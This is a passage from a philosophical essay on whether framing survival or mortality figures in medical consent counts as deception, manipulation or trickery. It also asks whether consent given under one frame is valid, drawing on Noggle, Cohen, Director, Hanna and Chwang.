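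The same is true of the doctor. If patients ordinarily hear "90 survive" as "at least 90 survive", she communicates a falsehood about what the evidence allows. The failed replications make it doubtful that patients hear it this way. The insincere signal is also a borderline case. Listeners often infer a speaker's attitude from a frame without realising it, so the inference looks more like an effect on their judgement than part of the message.

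Deception also requires an intention to cause the false belief, and Yeo points out that framing may lack this intention, making it manipulation instead. A doctor may know that the survival wording makes patients more likely to consent without knowing why. She then doesn't intend her patient to misread the number. But a seller who relies on patients mistaking a sales habit for a medical opinion intends them to believe something false.

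A speaker can also hide the reason for a choice of words without deceiving anyone. Cohen (2023) argues in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* that a general duty to reveal one's intentions would violate people's privacy. In one of Cohen's examples, Nicole asks her neighbour Isaac, a proud carpenter recovering from a stroke, to make her a shelf. She does need one, but her real aim is to restore his confidence. Cohen thinks she manipulates him without deceiving him. Withholding information becomes deceptive if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it.

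This condition distinguishes the doctor from the furniture salesman. A patient can reasonably expect his doctor's apparent confidence in an operation to reflect her medical opinion. If it doesn't, and she knows he is relying on it, she deceives him, even though a salesman who hides a similar motive might not deceive his customer.

Cohen thinks the label "deception" matters morally because deception always needs a justification, whereas much everyday manipulation does not. The label matters less on the trickery account, where a false belief is faulty however the speaker produced it.

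Simkulet prefers a third label, "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech by someone who doesn't care whether the audience believes what is said. Simkulet argues that a doctor who nudges cares what the patient chooses, not whether he understands. *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge* replies that nudging need not be bullshit, and that consent can be valid even when it is. The first point seems right, because a doctor may want her patient both to understand the odds and to consent.

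Some patients may respond to the frame without forming any false belief. Suppose a patient takes "90" to mean exactly 90 and knows that everyone at the hospital quotes survival rates, yet would consent only if the doctor states the survival rate rather than the death rate. Such patients probably exist, since telling participants in Leong's experiment that a computer had picked the wording did not noticeably weaken the effect. The doctor has not deceived him about the operation or her opinion of it. She could still have tricked him if her wording left him with too little fear, or made him think about survival when he should have been thinking about the risk of death.

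## Whether a true frame distorts feelings, attention or the weight given to a fact

To judge whether the doctor has tricked a patient who believes nothing false, we need to know what makes an emotion, a desire or a pattern of attention faulty, and whether the doctor's wording caused such a fault.

### Norms for belief, desire and emotion

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, pictures a manipulator as someone who operates another person's psychological levers, chiefly belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting, and a person acts manipulatively by trying to move one away from it. Noggle proposes these ideals:

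- *Belief.* A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it if and only if it is true and relevant to the situation.
- *Desire.* A person's desires should match his own beliefs about what he has most reason to do.
- *Emotion.* An emotion should suit the situation, and the beliefs it rests on should be true. It should also make facts stand out in proportion to their relevance.

Someone can violate these norms without telling a lie. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn, and she already knows that Hansel wants Chinese food, but he sulks so that she will give his wish more weight than it deserves. In another, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Peter has reason to be sad, but Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make him angry with her.

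Noggle also lists the "clever use of words with just the right connotations" among the manipulator's methods, and notes that it can change which known facts stand out. The norms can therefore apply even to a patient who can subtract 90 from 100.

Noggle's *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018) separates nudges that only improve people's information, which seem unobjectionable, from nudges that influence them in other ways. If a patient already knows both figures and his doctor's opinion, the doctor's choice of "90 survive" gives him no new information. Whether that choice is acceptable then depends on if it moves his feelings and attention towards or away from where they should be.

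In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle extends the idea into the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mistake can be a faulty mental state, as in trickery, or an akratic choice, one that goes against the person's own better judgement. Noggle uses akratic choice to explain nagging and other kinds of pressure. The book ends by applying the account to nudges, among other influences. Since the doctor isn't pressuring anyone, the question under the Mistake Account is again whether her patient ends up in a faulty mental state.

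The Mistake Account also offers a reason why it would be wrong to lead the patient into a mistake. Noggle argues that manipulation is presumptively immoral because mistakes are bad, although extreme situations can justify it. Cohen doubts that mistakes are bad in the right way to explain this, and they argue the point in a debate edited by De Marco and Davies, in *Manipulation*. The doubt seems reasonable. A confusing leaflet could make the patient think too little about the risk of death, but he would have more reason to feel wronged if his doctor had chosen her words to produce the same error. This dispute is about why tricking people is wrong, though, and both sides could still agree on whether the patient had made a mistake.

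### Attention and desire

The chances of dying and of surviving are both relevant to the patient's decision. Neither wording distracts him with something irrelevant, as Iago's hints distract Othello. If his attention is misdirected, the more likely cause is something the doctor leaves out. Noggle thinks leaving out a relevant fact can be manipulative, and cites charities that don't tell donors how much of their money goes to overhead, including large salaries for fund-raisers.

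Unlike those donors, the patient can work out the missing figure, but he may not think about it, since people seem to focus on whatever a speaker mentions. He neglects something he should consider if he hears "90 survive" and thinks only about surviving, or hears "10 die" and thinks only about dying. Noggle's norm of attention therefore counts against both wordings when a patient considers only what his doctor mentions. The norm doesn't determine which error is worse, because that depends on how much weight each outcome deserves.

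Noggle's norm for desires is less likely to apply. It concerns temptation, in which someone most wants to do something other than what he thinks he has most reason to do. If a patient has decided that a one-in-ten risk of death is too high, and his doctor keeps repeating that 90 in 100 patients survive in the hope that he will give in, she is tempting him to act against his own judgement. Usually, though, the patient hears the figure before he has made up his mind. The wording then affects what he thinks he has reason to do, and his desire follows. That desire satisfies the norm even if he gives the risk too little weight.

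### How much fear is fitting

Fear is harder to assess. Noggle suggests, as a general rule, that emotions such as hope are appropriate when someone wants something and believes it is true or likely, and that emotions such as fear are appropriate when he believes it is false or unlikely. Taken strictly, this rule implies that a patient with a 90% chance of survival should feel hope and no fear. But a passenger who learned that one in ten flights on his route crashed would have good reason to be afraid, even though he would probably arrive safely. The right amount of fear must depend on both how bad an outcome is and how likely it is. Noggle admits that we have no settled criteria for such cases, and that reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for hope or worry.

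Psychologists can measure how afraid the patient is under each wording, but they can't measure how afraid he should be, and the logical equivalence of the wordings doesn't settle that either. "10 die" may frighten him too much, "90 survive" may frighten him too little, or both.

A range of emotional responses may also be fitting. A nervous person and a calm one can both react sensibly to the same operation. If the patient's response falls within that range under either wording, the frame could change his decision without giving him a faulty emotion.

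The patient's other choices are better evidence of whether his fear is out of proportion. If he climbs mountains knowing the risk is similar, and objects to this operation only when he hears the word "die", the mortality wording has probably frightened him more than his own values justify. If he has turned down comparable risks after careful thought, his calm on hearing "90 survive" is more suspect.

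### Simkulet's dispute with Cohen

Cohen's *Nudging and Informed Consent* (2013) accepts that nudging can improperly exploit a patient's cognitive weaknesses but defends it in a wide range of other conditions. Cohen thinks nudging can help doctors do what is best for patients while respecting their autonomy. According to Simkulet, Cohen suggests that a doctor can choose non-medical terms to avoid making a patient anxious.

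Simkulet objects that if the anxiety is appropriate, a doctor who prevents it has not helped the patient understand his options, and so has not obtained informed consent. Simkulet's example is a doctor who describes rabies in such cuddly language that the patient isn't properly concerned about the painful death he faces without the vaccine. If the anxiety is inappropriate, however, wording that avoids it can be part of adequate disclosure, because it helps the patient see how he ought to feel about the facts.

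Simkulet and Cohen could agree that a doctor may calm a patient whose fear is excessive, although Simkulet wouldn't call that a nudge. The harder case is a patient whose fear fits the risk but will lead him to refuse a beneficial operation. Simkulet's argument rules out soothing him, whereas benefit to the patient is the sort of reason Cohen gives for nudging.

Simkulet's argument is weak where it infers a lack of understanding from a lack of fear. A retired surgeon who has performed the operation hundreds of times might face it calmly and still understand it better than almost any other patient. The trickery account doesn't depend on this inference. If the doctor's wording suppresses a fear that fits the risk, it has produced a faulty emotion, even in a patient who understands his options. The doctor could therefore have tricked him even though his consent was fully informed.

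Simkulet also takes different reactions to two frames as evidence that people understand them differently. One frame emphasises survival and the other death, and a physician's emphasis can give a patient a reason to act. This is plausible when the emphasis reflects the physician's medical judgement, but it doesn't explain why the students in Leong's basketball experiment responded just as strongly to a word they knew a computer had picked at random.

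### A good choice made in a faulty state

The patient may also give the risk too little weight and still make the right decision. In *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, Director overlooks this possibility by taking the trickery account to be about false beliefs alone. On Noggle's broader version, a doctor could trick her patient even while leading him to the true belief that surgery is right for him, if he reached that belief by losing sight of the ten deaths.

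According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Massimo Renzo similarly thinks a manipulator can make people do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. Director could respond by requiring the wording to improve the patient's feelings and attention as well as his decision. The doctor would then have to know much more than which treatment is best for the patient.

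Barnhill's condition, that the faulty state is typically or likely not in the person's self-interest, seems more favourable to the doctor. A patient who is a little too calm about an operation he needs may be better off for it. But his fault can also be accurately described as neglecting a risk of death, which typically isn't in his interest, so Barnhill's condition doesn't clearly excuse the doctor. According to the encyclopedia, people who agree that a nudge benefits its target still dispute whether it manipulates him.

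### What inconsistent choices show

Critics of framing often begin with the fact that the patient would have chosen differently under the other wording. Jason Hanna, whose argument Director discusses, thinks a patient's consent to an operation should hold under every morally relevant description of it. The survival rate and the mortality rate are both relevant descriptions, but this patient consents under one and would refuse under the other. Hanna concludes that there are strong grounds for saying both that the patient has waived his right not to undergo surgery and that he still has it.

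Director replies that people often consent for trivial reasons. A waiter may not withhold the salad special a customer ordered just because she would have ordered the steak if he had mentioned that instead. The philosopher Eric Chwang takes a middle position. He holds that framing effects sometimes threaten valid consent, much as ignorance does, and that the solution is to eliminate the effect.

They disagree about whether the doctor may go ahead with the operation. Her wording is trickery only if it produced a fault. If people choose differently under the two wordings, that doesn't show which wording produced a fault, or whether either did.

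A simple model shows why. Suppose a successful operation would relieve years of pain, and the patient values that relief at 1 and death during surgery at −L. If he weighs each outcome by its probability, he should consent when 0.9 is greater than 0.1 × L, which means L is below 9. Suppose "90 survive" halves the weight he gives to death and "10 die" doubles it. He will then consent after the survival wording if L is below 18, and after the mortality wording if L is below 4.5.

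| L | What he should do | After "90 survive" | After "10 die" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Consent | Consents | Consents |
| 6 | Consent | Consents | Refuses |
| 12 | Refuse | Consents | Refuses |
| 20 | Refuse | Refuses | Refuses |

The patients with values of 6 and 12 give identical answers, but the mortality wording leads one of them to the wrong decision and the survival wording misleads the other. A researcher who saw only their answers could not tell which wording misled which patient. The first and last patients never change their answers, but each wording still distorts how they weigh the risk, so consistent answers don't prove that a patient is thinking well.

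The model assumes that patients weigh death correctly before they hear the figures. Suppose instead that a patient has watched a relative die in surgery, and his dread already doubles the weight he gives to death. If the survival wording halves that weight, it corrects the distortion. In Noggle's terms, the doctor would be manipulating him only if she tried to move him further from the ideal. Noggle calls an attempt to move someone towards the ideal "non-rational counselling", such as describing starving children in vivid detail so that the listener will give their suffering its proper weight.

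A doctor might also need to increase a patient's fear. In a case from *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge*, Dr Manuel worries that her patient Drew doesn't grasp how serious his cancer is. She tells him that chemotherapy will be worse and give him less time than she expects, then corrects the figures once he is paying attention. Scott Gelfand, who devised the case, thinks Drew's consent is valid. A true frame might achieve the same without the lie. Hearing "10 die" could make a patient take the decision seriously if he has been treating major surgery as a routine appointment.

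Either kind of correction requires the doctor to know where the patient started. Gelfand points out that surgeons often have to obtain consent before they can learn a patient's values. A surgeon who always quotes the survival rate may help most of her patients but still lead a few, such as the patient with a value of 12, to accept an operation they would reject on reflection.

### Valuing one outcome in two ways

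So far the argument has assumed that at least one of the patient's conflicting choices must be wrong. In an article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2022, Bermúdez used Agamemnon's dilemma to challenge this. Agamemnon has these preferences:

- He would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people.
- He would rather fail his ships and people than murder his daughter.

Agamemnon also knows that following Artemis's will means murdering his daughter. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. In an ordinary cycle, someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Decision theorists usually consider this irrational, partly because a trader could keep charging the person to exchange one option for the next. Agamemnon's preferences form a cycle only if he has to treat the two descriptions of the killing as interchangeable. Bermúdez thinks he doesn't, because each description brings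 out reasons and emotions that the other hides. His duty to the fleet and his bond with his daughter are both real, and he would understand his situation less well if he used only one description.

The patient might defend himself in the same way. He thinks of years without pain when he hears "survive" and of the family he would leave behind when he hears "die". Both considerations matter, so perhaps he can value the operation differently under each description even though he knows the odds are the same.

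The journal published several replies. Mandel was unconvinced, and thought Bermúdez had paid too little attention to whether the frames used in experiments are equivalent. Levy agreed that responding to a frame can be rational, but for the different reason that a frame can serve as implicit testimony from the speaker. Sher and McKenzie were more sympathetic, and suggested placing Bermúdez's argument within a broader criticism of the assumption that a rational person can rank every pair of options.

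Sher and McKenzie's suggestion is the most helpful for the patient. He may have no exact value of L. If he can say only that death would be between 5 and 15 times as bad as relief would be good, his values don't settle whether he should consent. Either wording could then tip the decision without leading him to a wrong choice, even if "10 die" reveals no reason that "90 survive" hides. The wording might still work through excessive fear or neglect of the risk.

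Bermúdez's argument is also a weaker defense of the doctor than of the patient. Agamemnon deliberates with both descriptions in mind, but the doctor's patient has heard only one and may be thinking only about that one. If each frame reveals reasons that the other hides, a doctor who uses only one leaves some relevant reasons hidden. That supports the complaint about the patient's attention, even if a patient who considered both frames could rationally keep his conflicting preferences.

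### Whose standard counts

Even if the patient's fear is out of proportion, Noggle would judge the doctor by how much fear she herself thinks is fitting, rather than by an objective standard or the patient's own. One reason is that lying is judged in the same way, by whether the speaker believes what she says rather than whether it is true. The other reason is that people can obey a rule against manipulation only if they can tell when they are breaking it. A doctor may not know how much fear is objectively fitting, but she knows how much she thinks is fitting.

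*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* credits this approach with avoiding difficult debates about autonomy, freedom and practical rationality. The table compares the approach with Hanna's objective standard in the case of a doctor who says "90 survive" to reduce her patient's dread. It assumes that the wording does reduce his dread and doesn't leave him too calm.

| What the doctor thinks of his dread | What it really is | Manipulative by her standard? | Manipulative by an objective standard? |
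|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive | Excessive | No | No |
| Excessive | Fitting | No | Yes |
| Fitting | Fitting | Yes | Yes |
| Fitting | Excessive | Yes | No |

The well-meaning doctor belongs in the first two rows, because by her own standard she isn't manipulating him, even if she has misjudged his fear. Some philosophers find that too lenient. Gillian Brock put to Noggle the case of an advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion but sincerely believes in the message. Noggle answers that the advertiser is no more a manipulator than someone who says the earth is flat, and believes it, is a liar. We can still criticise such people for what they believe. Noggle thinks a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears isn't manipulating anyone, but may be doing something worse than a person who only pretends to be racist. Similarly, a doctor who has never bothered to learn how patients fare after the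 operation could deserve blame for her misjudgement without being manipulative.

The objective standard better describes what happened to the patient. In the second row he has lost a fear he had good reason to feel, whatever his doctor intended. But under this standard the doctor can manipulate him by accident, and the standard relies on a measure of how much fear is fitting, which nobody has worked out. Barnhill thinks people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently here. That may be because they ask two questions at once, whether the speaker acted manipulatively and whether the listener ended up manipulated. The doctor's own standard seems right for judging her conduct, and an objective one for judging the patient's state of mind. The doctor in the second row has then done him some harm in good faith, and should change her wording if she learns of it.

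Noggle rejects the patient's own standard partly because a speaker may not know it, but a doctor can often ask. Gelfand suggests explaining to patients early on how nudging works and asking whether they would welcome it. If a patient says he wants to hear the figures in whatever way will frighten him least, he has told his doctor what he considers ideal, and she is doing what he asked when she says "90 survive".

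The most common kind of doctor is missing from the table. Many doctors may have learned that patients respond better to survival rates without ever asking how frightened a patient ought to be. Such a doctor has no ideal level of fear in mind, so she can't be trying to move her patient away from it, and by Noggle's 1996 standard she doesn't seem to be manipulating him. That is hard to accept if she chose the wording to get his consent. Baron's point that a person can manipulate through recklessness fits her better, as does Michael Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence.

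An outsider would struggle to tell these doctors apart, because applying the speaker's standard requires knowing how frightened the doctor thinks her patient should be, how frightened she thinks he is, and what effect she expects her words to have. For this reason Noggle would rather encourage people to examine their own intentions than set up a system of blame. The political theorist Keith Dowding, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, says persuaders should not appeal to emotions they don't share, and the doctor can use this condition to examine her intentions. If a one-in-ten chance of dying in the same operation would frighten her, she should not choose her words to keep her patient calm about it.

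## Whether any description is neutral

A doctor accused of choosing her words for their effect could reply that no neutral words were available. She has to give her patient the odds somehow, and any way of giving them may affect his decision. Thaler and Sunstein defended nudges in general on this ground, and Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, consider it possibly the most important argument for the practice. In the doctor's case it runs as follows:

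1. She must tell the patient the survival rate, the mortality rate or both.
2. If she gives both, one has to come first.
3. Each of these choices can influence his decision.
4. So she can't avoid influencing him.
5. It can't be wrong to do what one can't avoid doing.
6. So choosing a frame, even for its effect, isn't wrong in itself.

In *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge*, Gelfand bases step 5 on the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that people have a duty to do only what they can do. Brooks (2013) goes further than Cohen in *Should we nudge informed consent?*, calling nudges inescapable as well as defensible.

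The doctor might try to get around step 1 by showing the patient a pie chart with nine-tenths shaded for survival. Chwang, in *Consent's Been Framed*, doubts that this would make the doctor neutral. A patient who pays more attention to red than to blue might consent if the survivors are red and refuse if the deaths are red, and neither colour scheme is neutral.

Step 4 is too strong, because many people in the lung cancer experiment would have decided the same way under either wording. Chwang also thinks the wording probably matters little when an operation almost always succeeds or almost always fails. But if a patient would consent under one wording and refuse under the other, the doctor's choice of wording determines the patient's decision.

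### Three things "neutral" can mean

Whether such a patient could have heard a neutral description depends on what the word means. It has at least three senses:

- *Neutral in effect:* the wording makes no difference to the patient's choice.
- *Neutral in purpose:* the speaker did not choose the wording for its effect on his choice.
- *Neutral on reflection:* the wording leads to the choice he would make after considering every equivalent wording.

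The unavoidability argument succeeds if a neutral description is one that doesn't affect the choice. The patient had no view about this operation's one-in-ten risk before someone told him about it, so there was no earlier decision for a neutral wording to leave unchanged. The doctor can only compare one wording with another, and the wordings lead this patient to different choices.

Neutrality in purpose is different, because a doctor can influence people without aiming to. If she says "90 survive" because that is the wording in the hospital leaflet, she may change her patient's decision without having chosen the words to do so. Ivanković and Moles make a similar point about Thaler and Sunstein's own example, in which Carolyn is in charge of school cafeterias and knows that students tend to take the food they notice first. She could arrange the food for the students' health, for profit or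 at random. Any of these arrangements would have some influence on the students, but only the first would be paternalistic.

Neutrality on reflection is easier to achieve than the argument suggests. Suppose a patient would consent under one wording and refuse under the other. If the patient would reach a definite decision on reflection, one of the wordings must lead to that decision. In the earlier model, the survival wording does so for a patient who thinks death is 6 times as bad as pain relief is good, and the mortality wording does so for one who thinks it is 12 times as bad.

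No single wording is neutral in this sense for everyone. Chwang imagines two patients who would both refuse an operation if told the mortality rate and consent after seeing a pie chart, although only one genuinely wants the operation. A patient who would still be undecided after reflection has no reflective choice for a wording to match.

Step 6 therefore doesn't follow. The doctor has to use some frame, but she can avoid choosing it for its effect, and she may be able to avoid one that leads her patient away from his considered choice.

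### The crowded subway

Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the gap with a story. Jones is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse bumping the rival out of the car on purpose.

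Several critics of nudging think intention makes the difference. Douglas, in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, quotes Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who say that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". They think this holds even when flaws in a person's deliberation would have influenced the choice just as strongly without the shaping.

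Douglas examines the claim that a nudge is harmless because it only replaces one influence with another of the same kind. This claim is closely related to the unavoidability argument. If cafeteria staff sprayed a safe drug into the air that gave customers a mild desire for vegetables, many people would object. Yet the customers' brain chemistry would have affected their choice of lunch anyway, for instance through thirst or low blood sugar, so the spray also replaces one influence with another of the same kind.

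A defender of the doctor could answer that the spray, unlike ordinary brain chemistry, is meant to push customers towards a particular choice. But purpose also distinguishes a frame the doctor picks to win consent from one she uses out of habit. If it matters for the spray, it is hard to see why it shouldn't matter for her words.

In *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, Director replies to the subway case that if Jones must bump into someone, he should do it harmlessly or helpfully. The case would then show only that people shouldn't nudge others into harm. This answers Noggle's version of the case, but not one in which Jones pushes an unfit stranger off the train one stop early because the walk will do him good. The stranger can still complain, even if Jones is right about the walk. If the stranger did want to get off there, Jones could have told him that this was his stop, just as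 the doctor could openly recommend the operation.

### Framing towards the patient's good

In a more careful version of the unavoidability argument, Director allows that framing may be manipulative and that manipulation may always be wrong to some degree. But if the doctor will manipulate her patient whichever frame she uses, the wrong is the same with either frame and can't help her choose between them. Director concludes that she should use the frame that leads the patient towards what is good for him.

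In symbols, let b₁ and b₂ be the good that the two wordings do, and w the wrong that each involves. If b₁ is greater than b₂, then b₁ − w is greater than b₂ − w, whatever the size of w. This reasoning settles what the doctor should do only if w is the same for both wordings and she has no third option that involves less of it. Whether those conditions hold depends on what makes manipulation wrong:

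- *The speaker's aim.* The doctor can avoid this wrong by following a fixed rule about wording, so she does have another option.
- *A faulty mental state.* On the trickery account, w can differ between the wordings. If "10 die" would terrify the patient and "90 survive" would leave him suitably cautious, only the mortality wording involves the wrong.
- *Influence as such.* Here w is the same on both sides and cancels out. But influence as such isn't wrong, since a doctor also influences her patient when she warns him of a risk he didn't know about.

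The wrong therefore cancels out only if it consists in something that isn't wrong to begin with.

Director's practical advice may still be good. Director takes the patient's good to be the medical option that best achieves what he wants, and assumes the doctor has made an honest effort to find that out. If she has succeeded and must use a single frame, framing towards his good will usually be neutral on reflection, which is better than choosing a frame out of habit.

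It is hard for the doctor to find out what her patient wants. Gigerenzer observes that advocates of nudging rarely try to discover people's preferences, because they think the answers depend on how one asks. If they are right, the doctor can't choose her frame by first asking him whether he would accept a one-in-ten risk of dying, because that question is already framed. She would learn more by asking how the pain limits his life, or which risks he has accepted before. But a doctor who knows her patient that well is also in a good position to recommend the operation openly.

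### Choosing by coin toss or by rule

The doctor could instead leave the choice to a coin toss or to a hospital rule that everyone hears the survival rate. According to Ivanković and Moles, some authors favour random arrangements because these leave nobody under another person's control.

Ivanković and Moles argue that experts can't escape responsibility so easily. In their version of the cafeteria case, Carolyn can predict roughly how every arrangement of the food will affect her customers, including the current one. When a customer complains that she is manipulating him, she answers that she has to pick some arrangement and will know the effects of any she picks. Bill, a novice who knows the effect of only one arrangement, can't use this excuse for trying it, because he could have picked another without knowing what it would do. Carolyn later loses her job, and staff who don't know the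 effects of her layout happen to recreate it. James, another expert, then takes over and is happy to leave it in place. Ivanković and Moles see no moral difference between his inaction and Carolyn's action.

If the doctor has always quoted survival rates and then reads about the lung cancer experiment, her position resembles James's. She now knows how her habit affects patients' choices, so keeping it is also a decision. Ivanković and Moles think people can't object to an arrangement merely because an expert made it, but can still object to where it leads them. They therefore don't conclude that the doctor may steer her patients wherever she likes.

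They are right that foresight brings responsibility. A cafeteria manager who knows that an iron-rich dish could seriously harm customers with a rare blood condition is accountable for promoting it, even if she only meant to help everyone else. They are less convincing when they suggest that foreseeing an effect is close to intending it. They cite Knobe's experiments, in which people often judged a foreseen harm much as they would an intended one. But in the same research, people usually did not regard a foreseen benefit as intentional, and a doctor who says "90 survive" generally expects the operation to benefit her patient. Her intention also affects what she does next. If the patient still refuses, a doctor who chose the survival wording to get consent will try something else, while one who was following a rule has no reason to.

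Ivanković and Moles admit that randomising can remove the expert's control, but they object that it is often impractical, as in designing a park, or gives up too much good. A doctor can easily randomise between two sentences, so the remaining question is how much good that would give up.

Suppose that 70% of the patients whose decision depends on the frame would consent on reflection. Always quoting survival rates leads those 70% to the choice they would make on reflection, and always quoting mortality rates does so for the other 30%. Choosing the frame by coin toss does so for half of the patients on average, whatever the mix. A doctor who picks the frame for each patient does better than the coin toss if she judges more than half of them correctly, but she has to judge more than 70% correctly to do better than always quoting survival rates. A doctor with modest insight into her patients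 would therefore serve them better by always quoting survival rates.

A hospital that adopts the rule for this reason has chosen a wording for its effect, though not for its effect on any particular patient. A private clinic could adopt the same rule to sell more operations. A doctor who follows the rule may have no purpose of her own in choosing the words, but whoever made the rule may have had one. Choosing the wording by coin toss avoids this problem because nobody then picks it for its effect.

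Under either policy, a patient who knows how the doctor chose her words has no reason to take them as a recommendation. Even though their purpose is neutral, the words may still sway him, as the phrase in Leong's experiment swayed students who knew that a computer had picked it.

Choosing the wording by coin toss also has an uncomfortable consequence. Suppose two patients are alike in every way that matters, and both would consent only under the survival wording. One hears that wording and consents, while the other hears the mortality wording and refuses. The surgeon may apparently operate on the first but not the second, although they differ only in the result of the coin toss.

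### Whether consent under one frame is valid

Philosophers have argued about this most closely when discussing medical consent. A patient has a right not to be cut open, and he normally waives it by consenting. Four philosophers disagree about whether he still waives it if he would have refused had the same facts been worded differently.

| | Does framing undermine consent? | What should the doctor do? |
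|---|---|---|
| Hanna | Yes, which casts doubt on the importance of consent | Steer the patient towards the medically better option |
| Chwang | In medicine, yes, if ignorance does | Try to remove the framing effect |
| Cohen | Not necessarily | Steer the patient towards the medically better option |
| Director | No | Frame towards the option that best achieves what the patient wants |

Hanna argued in 2011 that this patient seems both to have waived his right and to have kept it. Hanna concludes that the patient's actual choice doesn't settle whether the surgeon may proceed, though it may seem obvious that only the actual choice counts. The patient would have chosen differently under the other wording, and, as Director reports, Hanna finds it hard to believe that the permissibility of surgery could depend on "something as trivial as how the question is asked". Nor does Hanna think it helps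 to ask what the patient would have chosen in some hypothetical situation. Since framing effects are common and, in Hanna's view, unavoidable, his conclusion threatens the idea that consent has moral force of its own.

Much of the appeal of Hanna's argument comes from its comparison with ignorance. If a patient agrees to an operation but would have refused had he known about a serious risk, most people think his consent is defective. Since it matters there that he would have refused, one can fairly ask why it shouldn't matter when he would have refused under a different framing.

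Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, denies that a tendency to reverse one's choice between frames is enough to invalidate consent. Gelinas emphasises that, in the ignorance case, Hanna treats the patient's readiness to refuse as important because it shows that the patient lacked information. If two frames are equally informative, a reversal between them doesn't show that the patient lacked information.

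Gelinas adds that people may understand one of two logically equivalent frames better than the other. If patients regularly understood the facts less well from negative wordings, and the doctor knew this, the mortality wording might not be an adequate description on its own. The patient's readiness to refuse under it would then be weak evidence that he had kept his right. The same would apply to the survival wording if patients understood that one less well. Hanna's paradox depends on both descriptions being adequate, which is partly a question for psychologists.

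The paradox also involves mistaking a disposition to refuse for a refusal. People waive a right by agreeing, even if they would have refused had the request been worded differently. Director's point about trivial reasons applies here, since a guest who accepts an invitation because he is in a good mood has not declined it, even if he would have in a bad mood.

### Whether the frame makes consent defective

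Director considers two principles that might support Hanna. The first is that consent is invalid if it depends on an influence that gives the person no further information, but everyday examples such as moods count against this. The second is that consent is invalid if it depends on something that should not affect the decision. Director finds this more plausible but thinks it assumes paternalism, because it would let others disregard a competent adult's decision as irrational.

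This objection is strong against someone who wants to override a refusal, but much weaker against someone who doubts that a person's consent is valid. If the patient's consent to surgery is defective, the surgeon should not operate yet. She can restate the figures in different words and ask him again, which takes a minute and doesn't override his decision.

Director also argues that framing doesn't undermine autonomy on either of two common views of it. If autonomy means choosing in line with one's own desires, framing that steers a patient towards what he wants supports it. If autonomy depends on how the decision came about, Director thinks indoctrination might undermine it but a single conversation is too weak an influence to do so. The claim about single conversations can't be right for consent in general, because a doctor can make a patient's consent invalid with a one-sentence lie about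 the survival rate. How an influence affects the patient's understanding of his decision matters more than its size.

According to Chwang, Cohen defends consent under framing in three ways:

- The function of informed consent, on a theory Cohen takes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, is to prevent coercion and deception, and framing is neither.
- Respect for autonomy comes before the patient's interests, but when autonomy allows more than one interpretation, we should choose one that also serves those interests.
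- The preference he expresses is his actual preference, even if a frame produced it, and the opposite preference is only hypothetical.

Chwang answers that limiting the concern to coercion and deception assumes what Cohen needs to prove. Someone who takes advantage of a drunk person's agreeableness to have sex may neither coerce nor deceive, but the consent is still invalid. Blumenthal-Barby (2013), in *On Nudging and Informed Consent*, describes a doctor who offers a patient $100,000 to choose one treatment over another. The patient believes nothing false, but the offer is still morally troubling. Chwang also thinks that Cohen's flexible interpretation of autonomy would let a doctor exploit a patient's ignorance whenever that served his interests.

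The appeal to actual preferences is Cohen's best argument. The patient's refusal after hearing "10 die" would have depended on a frame just as much as his consent did, so critics can't assume that the refusal expresses what he wants. But this shows only that neither answer is a better guide to his preferences than the other. Chwang notes that a patient who agrees in ignorance has also given actual consent, and we still want something better than that.

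Blumenthal-Barby compares Cohen's patient to someone whose surgeon has implanted a preference in his brain. The comparison goes too far, because a patient who has heard "90 survive" can still think about the deaths, ask questions or change his mind. But it shows that a person can have a preference that isn't his own.

Valid consent doesn't rule out trickery by the doctor. Director accepts that an "evil doctor" could act wrongly by framing a choice against the patient's interests and still obtain valid consent.

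Director also has a reservation about secrecy. In a 2015 study, researchers interviewed 21 people about nudges, and most didn't mind them if the intentions were good. But some said they would dislike discovering later that someone had led them to a decision without their awareness. So few interviews can't settle whether patients who found out about framing would lose trust, but Director thinks doctors should disclose their framing if further research shows that they would.

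### Whether framing is like ignorance

Chwang agrees that framing doesn't usually invalidate consent. A man's purchase of a bicycle is valid even if he doesn't know how dangerous cycling is, or if he bought it because the shop told him that 90% of riders are satisfied rather than that 10% are not. Medicine has stricter standards about information because the stakes are higher and patients can't easily find and assess the facts themselves. Chwang thinks the same reasons apply to framing. A patient who can't reason consistently, like one who lacks information, is less likely to choose autonomously.

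Director replies that medicine isn't special. Buying a house is also a high-stakes decision, mechanics know more than their customers, and lawyers have authority over their clients. These examples show that each feature occurs outside medicine, but Chwang makes the conditional claim that framing should invalidate consent wherever ignorance would, in medicine or elsewhere. Director accepts that doctors have a special duty to inform, so the disagreement is about whether being swayed by a frame resembles being ignorant.

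The resemblance is close when the wording leads a patient with settled values to act against them. It is much weaker for the undecided patient whom McKenzie and colleagues have in mind. Chwang considers the objection that a frame might change what someone values, and answers that changing one's values because of a word is irrational. But the undecided patient doesn't need to change his values for the frame to sway him, and he may already have the information he needs and be thinking clearly.

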